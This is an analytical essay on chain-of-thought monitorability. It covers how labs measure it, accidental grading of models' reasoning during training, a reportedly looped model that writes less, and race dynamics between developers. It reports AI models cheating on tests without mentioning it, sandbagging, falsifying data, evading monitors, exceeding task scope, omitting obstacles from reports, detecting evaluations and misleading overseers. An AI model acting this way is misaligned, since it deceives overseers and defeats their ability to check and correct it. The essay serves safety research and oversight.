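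To score the monitor, the researchers also have to know what the model really did. In some of OpenAI's evaluations, they change the model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, and see whether its answers change. In others, they use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of several theorems, and ask the monitor which one the model used. The rest involve behaviour that researchers can check directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

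The evaluations with hints had a flaw. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 3 of 30 attempts without the hint and 24 of 30 with it. The hint clearly matters, and a good monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning. But if the figures are 3 and 4, the difference is probably chance. OpenAI originally counted such cases as if the hint had worked, so the monitor lost points for not finding signs of the hint even though it had probably had no effect.

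Guan and colleagues fixed this by using 60 percent of the attempts to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 40 percent to calculate the score. The correction changed one worrying result. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, the old method had shown monitorability falling late in a large training run, but by then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, leaving too little to measure.

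*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure that doesn't require a model to misbehave. A language model rates a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several frontier models did well on both. But a model might also get a high rating for a clear, complete derivation that is unrelated to how it chose its answer. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests that try to make a model evade its monitor.

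### What raises and lowers the score

OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models are fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. The main exception was Scruples, a test that looks for reasoning about whether to please the user, where monitorability was very low. Flattery had been a problem in OpenAI's own GPT-4o.

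Models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, probably because they write down more of what matters. A stronger monitor also helps, especially if it has time to reason and can see the chain of thought.

The researchers also got more text by asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This raised the score, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. But the score rose less when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the new reasoning behind it. Jer Crane saw only the answer when he questioned the agent that had deleted his company's database.

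Reinforcement learning did less harm to monitorability than Korbak and colleagues had feared. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability. The system card for a later model, GPT-5.5, reported monitorability mostly similar to that of past models, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*.

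Xiong and colleagues looked at the early rise more closely in two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights. They trained copies of each on different kinds of problems for 800 steps.

| Training data | Gain in score, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
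| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These are averages over both models. The early column uses the best result from the first 300 steps, so chance probably inflates it a little. Still, the gains clearly depended on the training data, and training on tasks that require following detailed instructions helped the most. Getting better at solving problems did not reliably make a model easier to monitor, and in some subjects the two moved in opposite directions.

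A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on what it writes. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and a model that attends more to the prompt may simply mention a hint more often. They also found lower monitorability on harder tasks, while the working-memory argument might lead one to expect the opposite. Their models were tiny by frontier standards, and most of their tests used hints, which a model can follow without any difficult reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about a long and complicated plot.

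### The monitorability tax and the legibility tax

A larger model does more computing for each token, so it can fit more reasoning between one word and the next. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training budgets differed by a factor of about 100, gave them the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal ability. It found that a small model that reasons at length can match a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor.

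Suppose two models answer a question equally well. The large model costs 10 cents per 1,000 tokens and needs 2,000 tokens, so its answer costs 20 cents. The small model costs 2 cents per 1,000 tokens but needs 15,000 tokens, so its answer costs 30 cents. The small model leaves 7.5 times as much reasoning to inspect, but each answer costs 50 percent more.

OpenAI calls this kind of cost a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for lost capability, because a developer willing to spend 30 cents could probably have got a slightly better answer by letting the large model write 3,000 tokens instead. OpenAI describes this loss as small. The tax looks modest next to the 100 to 1,000 times as much computing that weight-sparse models need, but it gives developers something weaker, a better view of what the model writes rather than of how its layers work.

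The estimate is rough. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The researchers measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, which are close to what the models had trained on. They also left out waiting time, and a customer may not want to wait for 15,000 tokens of reasoning when a competitor's model answers after 2,000.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers found a related trade-off in work on prover-verifier games. One model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and a weaker model checked them. The researchers rewarded the first model for correct solutions that the weaker model could verify. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The researchers called this loss a legibility tax.

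They rewarded clear explanations written for a reader. A student who solves a problem by guesswork can still hand in a tidy proof, and the teacher can check the proof without learning about the guesswork. An overseer looking for misconduct needs to see the model's rough reasoning, and she has to hope that it hasn't been trained to look neat.

### Why grading the reasoning can backfire

Suppose a developer trains a model on coding tasks and gives it a reward of 1 whenever its program passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time, but cheating always works. The developer notices that the model often writes about cheating in its chain of thought, so she starts deducting 0.5 whenever it does.

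| What the model does | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Before the change, training favoured cheating whether or not the model mentioned it. Afterwards, the best strategy is to cheat without mentioning it. With a larger deduction, honest work would score higher than open cheating, but silent cheating would still score highest. The developer would see fewer mentions of cheating and might conclude she had solved the problem. Hubinger's example of the gold coins has the same structure.

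She would do better to fix the tests and use the chain of thought only to find their weaknesses. Even this puts some pressure on the reasoning, according to Korbak and colleagues. If she keeps adjusting the training until her monitor finds nothing, she may select a model whose cheating the monitor can't detect. But this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a deduction on every attempt.

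### How OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong pressure on its models' reasoning, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had mistakenly let some graders read the chain of thought. Graders are language models that read a record of each attempt and help determine the reward in part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. OpenAI discovered the mistake after building a system to detect such errors and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

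OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably hadn't done much damage. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability had stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning to see how much grading it would take to change the text. All but one of these used more graded samples than the training of any released model.

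OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that the company's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

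The remaining doubt is about effects too small for OpenAI's comparison to detect. Even graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree with each other 3 percent of the time if their instructions differ slightly. The comparison would then miss an extra 1 percent of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 percent of them went through the faulty grader and the reasoning affected 1 percent of its grades, the affected grades would still cover 1.5 billion tokens. That might be more than most researchers have used to study how quickly such training damages monitorability.

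The review also considers a narrower harm. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of its attempts, and the faulty grader penalised every mention it scored. Over ten million attempts, the grader would score 150,000 and penalise 150. (The review's own figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication error.) Those 150 penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning the wish, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI's score would not show the change. Redwood Research puts the chance that the models learned to suppress something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

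Even then, if the model tried to do something harmful, its chain of thought would probably still reveal the attempt, because the model would have to reason about the action. But overseers would lose the earlier warning that the model had such aims. OpenAI's experiments don't settle this, because they tested other properties of the text, such as how confident it sounds, and training may change some properties faster than others.

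How convincing this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds its case very reasonable if we assume the missing details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if we assume OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people. The most important missing detail is how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which it treats as a trade secret. Outsiders could only partly audit OpenAI's mistake, though the company itself could debug it.

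### Anthropic's three exposures

Anthropic had already disclosed the same mistake in the training of Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes, all of which involved office work, graphical interfaces, or certain science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

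Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists earlier cases. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so. In December 2025, between these episodes, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the Opus 4.5 system card saying it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

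The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If an error affects 8 percent of episodes, a sample of 100 has over a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one affected episode (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). If it affects 0.01 percent, the chance is only about 1 percent. A developer could catch more errors by automatically changing the chain of thought in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem in its own training, but OpenAI found soon afterward that its training had been affected too.

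Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta do not appear to have disclosed a similar error. They may have avoided it or not checked for it. Some developers also shape the reasoning on purpose. Alibaba, for example, filtered the examples that its Qwen3 models learned from before reinforcement learning, removing reasoning that was incomprehensible or contained guesswork. This makes a model's reasoning easier to read but may teach the model not to write down its guesses.

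Better checks on graders, such as having an engineer read 100 samples of what they receive, would not catch two other causes. Companies often start a new model on reasoning written by older ones, so it can inherit their omissions. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's training goes back in this way to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training on answers can also affect the chain of thought. Claude models sometimes reason in their answers as well as in the chain of thought, and a researcher at Redwood Research guesses that they write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models largely for that reason, rather than because of the accidents.

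## Models that reason more before they write: the case of GPT-6 Astra

Accidental grading may teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought. A new architecture could shorten it more directly, by letting the model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly has such an architecture, and the company says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

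### Running the same layers twice

An ordinary language model sends its numbers through each layer once before writing a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that today's leading models have around 100 layers. In a model with recurrent depth, the output of a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so some or all of the layers run again before the model writes the token.

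An ordinary model with 100 layers scores the possible next tokens after layer 100. A model that runs all its layers twice instead sends the output of layer 100 back to layer 1, transforms it again with the same weights, and then scores the tokens.

The looped model does 200 layers' worth of computation, but the company has to store only 100 layers of weights. Suppose each layer has 2 billion weights and each weight takes two bytes. The looped model's weights then need 400 gigabytes of memory, while those of a model with 200 separate layers need 800. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the looped model's weights fit on five chips instead of ten. The looped model still does as much arithmetic per token as the 200-layer model, so its running costs don't fall by half.

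According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers. It might fall slightly short because training has to find weights that are useful on both runs. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, also describes looping as a way to get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Running the 100 layers twice instead of once doubles the arithmetic for each token, so a company breaks even if the looped model writes half as many tokens and saves money if it writes a third as many.

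But those missing tokens are what an overseer would read. Suppose again that each layer can do one step of a calculation, and that a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the result of the one before.

| Times the 100 layers run per token | Steps per token | Passes needed | Intermediate results written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 500 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

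Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but extra runs reduce the need to write in the same way.

The numbers that go around the loop can also hold far more information than a word can. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most about 18 bits (log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6), while a list of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits. A model won't use all of that capacity, but it no longer has to reduce an idea to a word before working on it further. An overseer could record the list but would then have to interpret 5,000 numbers.

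Researchers call reasoning in this form neuralese. In the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems feed their reasoning back to the first layer instead of writing it in a scratchpad. A model that runs its layers exactly twice before it has to write a token is a much milder case, because any calculation of more than 200 steps in a row still has to go through words.

### The leak and the reply

The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Hashim, the report relied on an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development". OpenAI promised in a blog post the same day to deploy the model "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

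Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He wrote that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post. Understanding AI has since described the change as fact. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

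The press reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and OpenAI has not disputed it. OpenAI itself stated the limit on depth. The figure of 100 layers run twice is only an illustration. Outsiders can't work out Astra's real numbers from Pachocki's comparison, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

His comparison is reassuring about the most extreme fear, which is that Astra does hundreds of pages of reasoning between one word and the next. Astra can't do that if its computation is at most twice as deep as that of a model from 2023. But Astra could still be much deeper than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Sol could have had 50 and Astra the equivalent of 200. Both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Depth also measures only the number of steps, not how much a model does in each one.

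### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the leak, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". This is much stronger evidence than the leak, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and would have preferred a better result.

OpenAI used the evaluations and monitorability score it had developed in earlier work. It tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, could infer from different parts of the record what Astra had done.

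| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, but closer when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row came from shorter chains of thought. Astra more often wrote a nearly empty chain of thought, or none at all, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length.

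That is only limited comfort to an overseer, because she has to work with whatever the model writes. Suppose Sol and Astra are equally easy to monitor at equal lengths, both scoring 0.5 when they write 500 tokens and 0.8 when they write 5,000. If Sol usually writes 5,000 tokens on a task and Astra usually writes 500, the overseer's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when her company switches from Sol to Astra. OpenAI saw something like this at the medium reasoning setting, where Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test.

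In a few tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it was long. In one, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like independent reasons for them. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal reorganization of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous but not necessarily a deliberate attempt to hide anything.

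OpenAI also prevented Astra from writing any reasoning and found that it could do far more this way than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the number of completions divided by the number of failures, so if Fable completed 20 percent of the tasks (odds of 0.25), Astra would have completed about 68 percent (odds of 2.15). OpenAI says it has no current plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning, but the model can still keep its written reasoning very short.

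Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide substantial reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

### A reassurance that lasted six months

The system card also reports a change in controllability, which is how well a model can alter its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding a certain word while it works on a problem. Developers want models to be bad at this, because a model that can alter its reasoning to follow a harmless request might also be able to alter it to mislead a monitor.

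In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they followed such instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. The models often noticed in their reasoning that they were failing and then went on failing. OpenAI called this good news for monitoring. By September, it had tested Astra on more than 13,000 tasks of this kind. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

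| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures remove one reason for thinking that Astra couldn't disguise its reasoning. They don't show that it normally does so, because they measure what it can do on request rather than what it does unprompted.

Astra's reasoning can still be very informative. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its assignment. The testers read its chain of thought in a subset of the runs and found that it had considered the scope in each one. So they could tell that it hadn't simply overlooked the limits, which they couldn't have learned from a log of its actions.

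### Architecture or ability?

If looping caused the decline, OpenAI could go back to an ordinary architecture and pay more for the same performance. If the cause was better training in general, every developer will face the same problem as its models improve, and the only sure way to avoid it would be to stop improving them.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that Astra's new architecture did not cause the change in controllability. It was also fairly confident that the change was not caused by any significant direct grading of the chain of thought. Unlike in previous models, controllability rose notably during reinforcement learning, and the rise correlated with Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning. These statements concern only controllability, so they don't rule out the architecture as a cause of the rest of the decline. They also don't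 explain why Astra writes less, which accounted for most of the fall in the monitorability score.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models. It covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The researchers measured how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved what models could do without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could improve their control over the chains they write.

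This fits what OpenAI had said about Astra in September. An architectural change could make a model write less without making it better at disguising what it writes.

OpenAI calls both measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. The first shows what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the model may still write it all out. The second shows whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning. Neither measures whether a monitor would catch a model misbehaving, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI still concluded from both measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

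To judge pretraining, the study uses perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss from ordinary training:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 each time has a perplexity of 4, which makes it as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can consistently do more without a chain of thought, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can add to the effect.

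The history of OpenAI's models makes this plausible. In November, Pachocki published the company's perplexity figures and proposed that developers use the measure when setting shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from work after pretraining, including teaching models to reason in writing. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the figures show a very large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If the figures are right, overseers had a few years in which models became much more capable mainly by writing more, and that period is ending. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that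 it used only a small amount of test text.

Even if pretraining and architecture both contributed to the decline, it is hard to say how much of it each one caused. Suppose an older model can solve 10 percent of a set of problems without writing. Looping alone raises this to 15 percent, better pretraining alone raises it to 25 percent, and the two together raise it to 40 percent. Looping then accounts for 5 points if we add it first and 15 if we add it second. Looping may also lower perplexity, in which case anyone using perplexity to measure the effect of pretraining would attribute some of looping's effect to pretraining. It would be fairer to train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity and then compare what they can do without writing.

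My rough examples of steps per layer suggest that doubling a model's depth would let it do tasks about twice as long, but Astra's reported gain was closer to tenfold.

 

Task length need not grow in step with depth, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that looping was not the only cause.

### Whether any loss is too much

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the leak, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo responded only by swearing. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, called the chain of thought a slender thread and said it would be dangerous to sacrifice it for a performance gain. He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

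Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo all signed the 2025 warning by Korbak and colleagues, and Pachocki still supports it. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that he warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored. He and his critics disagree about whether a developer may give up a little monitorability if it keeps most of it.

According to Hashim, critics think companies should never trade monitorability for performance, because a small trade makes the next one easier to defend. If running the layers twice is acceptable, a competitor can argue that running them three times is too. Understanding AI reports the same worry, that OpenAI's future models might use looping more heavily if it works well in Astra. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also want companies to avoid any further loss of monitorability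 while they rely on monitoring for safety.

A strict rule of this kind is hard to apply consistently. A model with 200 separate layers can also perform 200 steps before each token, and OpenAI had already found that larger models can manage with less written reasoning. A ban on everything that lets a model write less would therefore rule out most ways of improving it. A ban on looping alone would be easier to follow, but developers could get similar results by adding layers. The best reason to single out looping is that it adds depth without new weights, whereas each additional layer takes up more memory.

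On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) conceded in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. He does not list architecture as a cause, although the November study, which he co-authored, examines it among other influences.

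OpenAI defends releasing Astra by arguing that a well-behaved model needs less monitoring. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 percent for Sol.

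These results would be more convincing if the testers could be sure that Astra didn't know it was being tested. At a high reasoning setting, its chain of thought mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. Testers can also count only the suspicions that a model writes down, so a model that writes less may suspect a test more often than the count shows. If people need to monitor a model's reasoning to interpret its test results, good results are a poor substitute for that monitoring. Pachocki himself says that being able to check whether alignment methods work is arguably even more important than the methods themselves, and that OpenAI's main bet for doing so has been to monitor the chain of thought.

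### Watching a model that writes less

Pachocki hopes to supplement written reasoning with activation monitoring, which uses the numbers computed inside the network. Researchers can record these numbers during runs in which they know, for example, whether the model was deceptive, and train a small program to tell the two kinds of run apart. The program can then check new runs as they happen. This method would also work on a looped model, because anyone with access to the system can read the numbers from each pass through the layers.

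Such a monitor might flag a run as possibly deceptive without showing what the model is planning. It also depends on good examples. If the researchers have only examples of small lies, it may miss a more elaborate deception. If developers train the model until the monitor stops raising alarms, they run into the problem of Hubinger's gold coins again.

Pachocki also mentions confessions, in which a developer trains a model to report, after finishing a task, whether it broke any rules. The developer can reward the report only for honesty, so that admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the task. Unlike the agent that Jer Crane questioned, such a model has been trained to report honestly. But the developer can reward honesty only when she knows what happened, and she has to hope that the model will also confess to misconduct she would never have discovered.

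Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a model answers A or B equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If she can predict the answer with 90 percent accuracy after reading the reasoning, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has given her about 0.53 bits, while an empty chain of thought would have given her none.

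The method doesn't reward the model based on a monitor's verdict, so the model has no direct incentive to fool the monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to compress its reasoning and one that had learned to obscure it from a monitor. The method might help with a model like Astra, which can write useful reasoning but often doesn't. However, a reader may be able to predict an answer perfectly from reasoning that leaves out why the model chose it. In the health questions, a chain of thought that gave only clinical reasons would have let a reader predict Astra's answer without learning that the patient's opinion had influenced it.

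A commenter on Marcus's post thought that developers should stop models from doing things they shouldn't do instead of paying so much attention to their reasoning. In the PocketOS case, a 48-hour delay on deletions would have protected the data whatever the agent was thinking. OpenAI also expects monitors to catch many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. But permission checks can't make a model do its best, and if a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, its actions may look just like honest failure.

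### GPT-6.2 Astra

In the system card for the first Astra, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it didn't say what the limit was. It also warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehaviour.

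OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These omissions affect ordinary customers, who usually see the model's report but not its reasoning.

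Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But thezvi expects that reading the chain of thought will soon have little value where it matters most, and sees no sign of a plan to reverse the decline. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI says it is studying whether it can reverse the rise in controllability and is working on other kinds of monitoring. Still, OpenAI released another model that was harder to monitor before showing that any of this work could make up for the loss.

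The reasoning of the next models may be even harder to read. In November, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased systems far more advanced than their public ones and were struggling to control them. The sources said that advanced models were making their reasoning less visible and sometimes gave false explanations to convince human overseers. Neither claim comes with a measurement, but the one about less visible reasoning agrees with what OpenAI has published about Astra.

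## Competition and secrecy

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, yet OpenAI has released two Astra models in a row that were harder to monitor than their predecessors. A company may release such models despite its chief scientist's worries if it expects to lose customers to a rival that releases them. Secrecy makes this worse, because companies can't see what their rivals are building and outsiders can't check whether any company is keeping its promises.

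### A game with two developers

In a simple game, two developers can both end up with opaque models even though each would prefer that both models be readable. The numbers are invented and could stand for billions of dollars. An opaque model's greater efficiency is worth e = 1 to its developer. If the other developer's model is still readable, the developer of the opaque model also takes customers worth s = 3 from its rival. But each opaque model raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and this added risk costs each developer h = 1.

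If only developer A chooses opacity, A gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 and B gets −3 − 1 = −4. If both choose opacity, neither takes customers from the other, but each bears the risk from two opaque models and gets 1 − 2 = −1. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| A goes opaque | 3, −4 | −1, −1 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by going opaque whatever the other does. Opacity gives A 3 instead of 0 if B stays readable, and −1 instead of −4 if B goes opaque, so A gains 3 either way. The same is true for B, so both go opaque and get −1 each, when they could have had 0 each by staying readable.

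With letters in place of the numbers, going opaque changes a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever its rival does:

rival readable: (s + e − h) − 0 = s + e − h

rival opaque: (e − 2h) − (−s − h) = s + e − h

So a developer gains from opacity whenever s + e is greater than h. If both choose it, each ends up with e − 2h, so they lose only if e is less than 2h. If the efficiency gain were 2.5 instead of 1, each would end up with 0.5, and neither would want an agreement to stay readable. The public might still want one, because h doesn't include harm to people outside the two companies.

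A penalty for opacity makes readability the better choice if it is larger than s + e − h, which is 3 here. With a penalty of 4, A gets −1 from being opaque and 0 from being readable when B is readable. When B is opaque, A gets −5 from being opaque and −4 from being readable. A penalty of 1 would cancel the efficiency gain, but A would still choose opacity because the customers at stake are worth three times as much.

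Developers release new models every few months, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose two developers keep their models readable until one switches to opaque models, after which both build opaque models for good. The first to switch gains 3 points once and loses 1 point in every later round. If there is always a 75 percent chance of another round, it can expect three more rounds (0.75 ÷ 0.25), and the losses cancel the gain. With any higher chance, staying readable is the better choice. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the switch, the chance has to be above about 87 percent for staying readable to be better. An agreement to stay readable therefore depends on each developer seeing what the others do, and it fails if a developer thinks the next model or two will decide the race.

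### Earlier models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

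The result depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other. Suppose A's skill exceeds B's by 0.3, and both know it. If B considers losing as bad as a disaster, A can raise its safety level only to 0.3 before B would cut its own safety enough to overtake. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If B minds losing only half as much, A can raise its safety to 0.6, because B would rather lose to a careful rival than win by being careless.

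Adding teams can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that sees a rival's benchmark scores learns how close the race is, and may cut corners as a result. Visibility helps in the repeated game because the information there is different. Teams see each other's monitorability scores, from which they can learn whether competitors are still keeping their reasoning readable.

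Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), argue that competing companies may spend too little on safety but can sometimes escape the dilemma. They recommend making cooperation more likely by reducing what a company loses if it cooperates alone (the −4 in the table), reducing what it gains by exploiting a cooperative rival (the 3), or increasing what it loses when nobody cooperates (the −1). They also stress trust, but trust doesn't help in the game as it stands, because a company does better by being opaque whatever its rival does.

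A small change to the game can make trust matter. Suppose researchers refuse to work for a developer if it is the only one with opaque models, which lowers its payoff by 4. If both developers have opaque models, researchers have nowhere better to go, so neither developer loses them. Going opaque alone now gives a developer −1 instead of 3. Each developer does best by copying the other, so both will keep their models readable if each trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise both will go opaque.

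### Does the game fit?

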